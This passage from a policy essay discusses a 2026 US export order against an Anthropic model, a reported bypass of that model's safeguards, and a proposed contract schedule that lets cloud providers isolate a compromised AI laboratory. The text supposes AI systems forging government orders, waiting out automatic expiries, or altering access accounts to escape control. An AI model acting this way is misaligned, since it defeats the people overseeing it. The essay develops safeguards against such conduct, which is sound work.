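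But the legal basis is uncertain. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. Even if Commerce wins, export law would be hard to use against an AI system running in a Virginia data centre with no foreign users, because nothing would be leaving the country.

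A nationality rule meant to protect a laboratory could also hinder its response to an attack. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that keeping foreign employees away from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it.

### Amazon's reported part in the order

Amazon, AWS's parent company, may have helped bring about the order. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns with senior officials that week. Amazon did not confirm this. A spokesperson said that governments often ask for the company's views on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions, according to Insider.gr's *Amazon*.

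David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Outsiders can't easily tell how serious the flaw was, because the letter gave no details of the concern and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence.

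The episode is the best recent argument that an emergency power over AI companies could be arbitrary. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to. Commerce relaxed the order for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June, after 18 days. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and work with the government on standards for later models.

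Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Both were discussing the release of models, but a law on stopping a laboratory's machines would need the same safeguards and a much shorter timetable.

### A model contract schedule

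Without waiting for Congress, a laboratory and its provider could add a schedule to their contract that governs what happens if the laboratory's administrators are compromised. NIST already recommends that contracts define what a provider may do during an incident, and parts of the following schedule adapt arrangements that AWS and Microsoft offer. No source proposes the schedule as a whole, and its numbers are untested suggestions.

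| Term | What the two companies would agree |
|---|---|
| Named contacts | The laboratory lists five people and an outside trustee, with telephone numbers that do not depend on its systems. The provider names a duty manager who can act at any hour. |
| Triggers | The provider may act on a request from one listed person, confirmed by a return call. It may act without a request if its own records show two independent signs of compromise and it cannot reach anyone on the list within 30 minutes, or if the laboratory's machines are attacking the provider or another tenant. |
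| Permitted steps | The provider may block deletions, new identities and permission changes, isolate agreed networks, and copy disks without reading them. It may not delete anything, and it switches off automatic clean-up. |
| Time limit | A second listed person reviews the restrictions within 4 hours. The trustee reviews them after 72 hours and every 72 hours after that. |
| Restoration | Three of the five contacts approve it in separate calls. |
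| Drills | The companies practise twice a year, once outside working hours. |
| Good-faith protection | The provider pays only a small agreed share of the losses from an honest mistake made within the schedule. |
| Review | The provider gives written reasons within 24 hours. An outside reviewer examines the records within 30 days. |

The triggers are a closed list, which is the main protection against an arbitrary cut-off. The provider couldn't use the schedule just because it disliked the laboratory's products, wanted its machines back or had heard a rumour. It would keep its ordinary right to suspend the service for other reasons, so a laboratory should also ask for a term that forbids using that right to get around the schedule. Providers that compete with the laboratory might welcome this term, since it would help them answer accusations of sabotage.

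The time limit applies only to decisions. A restriction would stay in place until the people entitled to lift it agreed, because an AI system could wait out an automatic expiry. The laboratory would pay the trustee to be available and name a substitute in case the trustee couldn't be reached.

How much protection to give the provider depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that isolating a sound laboratory's network for four hours costs $2 million, and that leaving a compromised one connected causes $2 billion of harm, of which the provider bears $50 million, or 2.5 percent. By the earlier formula, isolation is worthwhile for everyone together when the chance of compromise is above 0.1 percent (2/2,002). A provider that had to pay the whole $2 million for a mistaken isolation would act only above 3.8 percent (2/52). If it paid 2.5 percent of that cost, or $50,000, its threshold would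 also be 0.1 percent (0.05/50.05).

Matching the two shares therefore gives the provider the right incentive, at least in theory. Complete immunity would go too far, because a provider that lost nothing from a mistake would have little reason to check an alarm before acting on it. In practice, most laboratories would refuse to be isolated on a 0.1 percent chance, which is partly why the schedule requires two independent signs.

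A drill should test the parts most likely to fail. The companies could isolate a small test cluster on a Sunday morning and time how long it takes to reach three approvers. They could also have one contact deny a genuine request, to see whether the provider's staff follow the procedure. If the laboratory rents bare-metal servers or a building, the drill should cover those too. The provider would need to bind any subcontractor that operates the machines to the same terms, since the provider can do little to keep its promise if another company controls them.

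### Misuse, secrecy and foreign customers

Impostors are likely to try to use an emergency route. In 2021, Apple and Meta reportedly gave customers' details to hackers who forged emergency requests from the police. An AI system could forge an order from the Commerce Department as easily as a message from a head of security. The provider should check any such order by calling the agency on a published number, and should tell the trustee about the order unless the law forbids it.

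The schedule could also narrow what counts as a government order. AWS's standard terms let it terminate an account to comply with a government's "requests", which might include an informal telephone call. A laboratory could ask the provider to act only on legally binding written orders. The provider could still share its concerns with officials, as Amazon's chief executive reportedly did, but the laboratory could ask to hear of any security concern first. The schedule would need an exception for cases where the provider suspected the laboratory's managers.

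Confidentiality is easier to protect, because none of the permitted steps requires the provider to read the laboratory's files. The provider would look for the two signs of compromise in control-plane records and usage data. The outside reviewer would need to see some of these records, and should not work for a competitor of either company. Copied disks could stay encrypted until the incident lead or the trustee released the keys. A laboratory that uses confidential computing would lose very little of the secrecy it pays for.

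The schedule does less for people in other countries. Heim and colleagues recognise that other governments will be concerned about providers that answer to the US government, and the Fable order gave those governments a reason to be. Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California specialist quoted by Reuters, complained that the order "even bans Canadians and Brits employed at Anthropic". A Toronto hospital that relied on a US laboratory's model could lose access because of a dispute in which Canada had no say.

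The laboratory can limit that damage by arranging a substitute model for essential services and requiring two contacts to approve disconnecting them. It should also choose contacts of more than one nationality, so that one order can't exclude them all. But no clause in a private contract lets a US provider ignore a valid US order. Governments that can't accept this would have to keep their essential services on machines outside US control, which would cost more and might be less secure.

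### What would still need a law

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so if the provider isolated a laboratory and a hospital lost a service as a result, the hospital could still sue the provider. A statute could protect providers from such lawsuits if they act honestly within a published procedure. US law already protects banks in a similar way when they report suspicious transactions, and Heim and colleagues use financial regulation as a model for their scheme.

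Under the schedule, a company in Hugging Face's position could warn the provider but couldn't require it to act. A statute could also help the victims of a compromised laboratory by requiring providers to examine credible reports of attacks from a tenant's machines and tell the victim what they did. Lawmakers would need to amend the Stored Communications Act if they also wanted providers to share the contents of messages.

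California could encourage such contracts without a new law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing severe risks, including how they will respond to critical safety incidents. A laboratory could commit in its framework to having an emergency schedule with every provider, while keeping the names and numbers private. The laboratory would then be legally required to keep that commitment, and could cite the requirement when negotiating with a reluctant provider.

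Contracts can't help when a developer owns its machines and buildings, because it has no outside provider. A legislature could require such a developer to give a separate infrastructure team the same powers and contact list as a provider, with accounts that the research staff and their AI agents can't change. The team would be less independent than a provider because it would still report to the developer's chief executive, but its engineers could reach the power switches.
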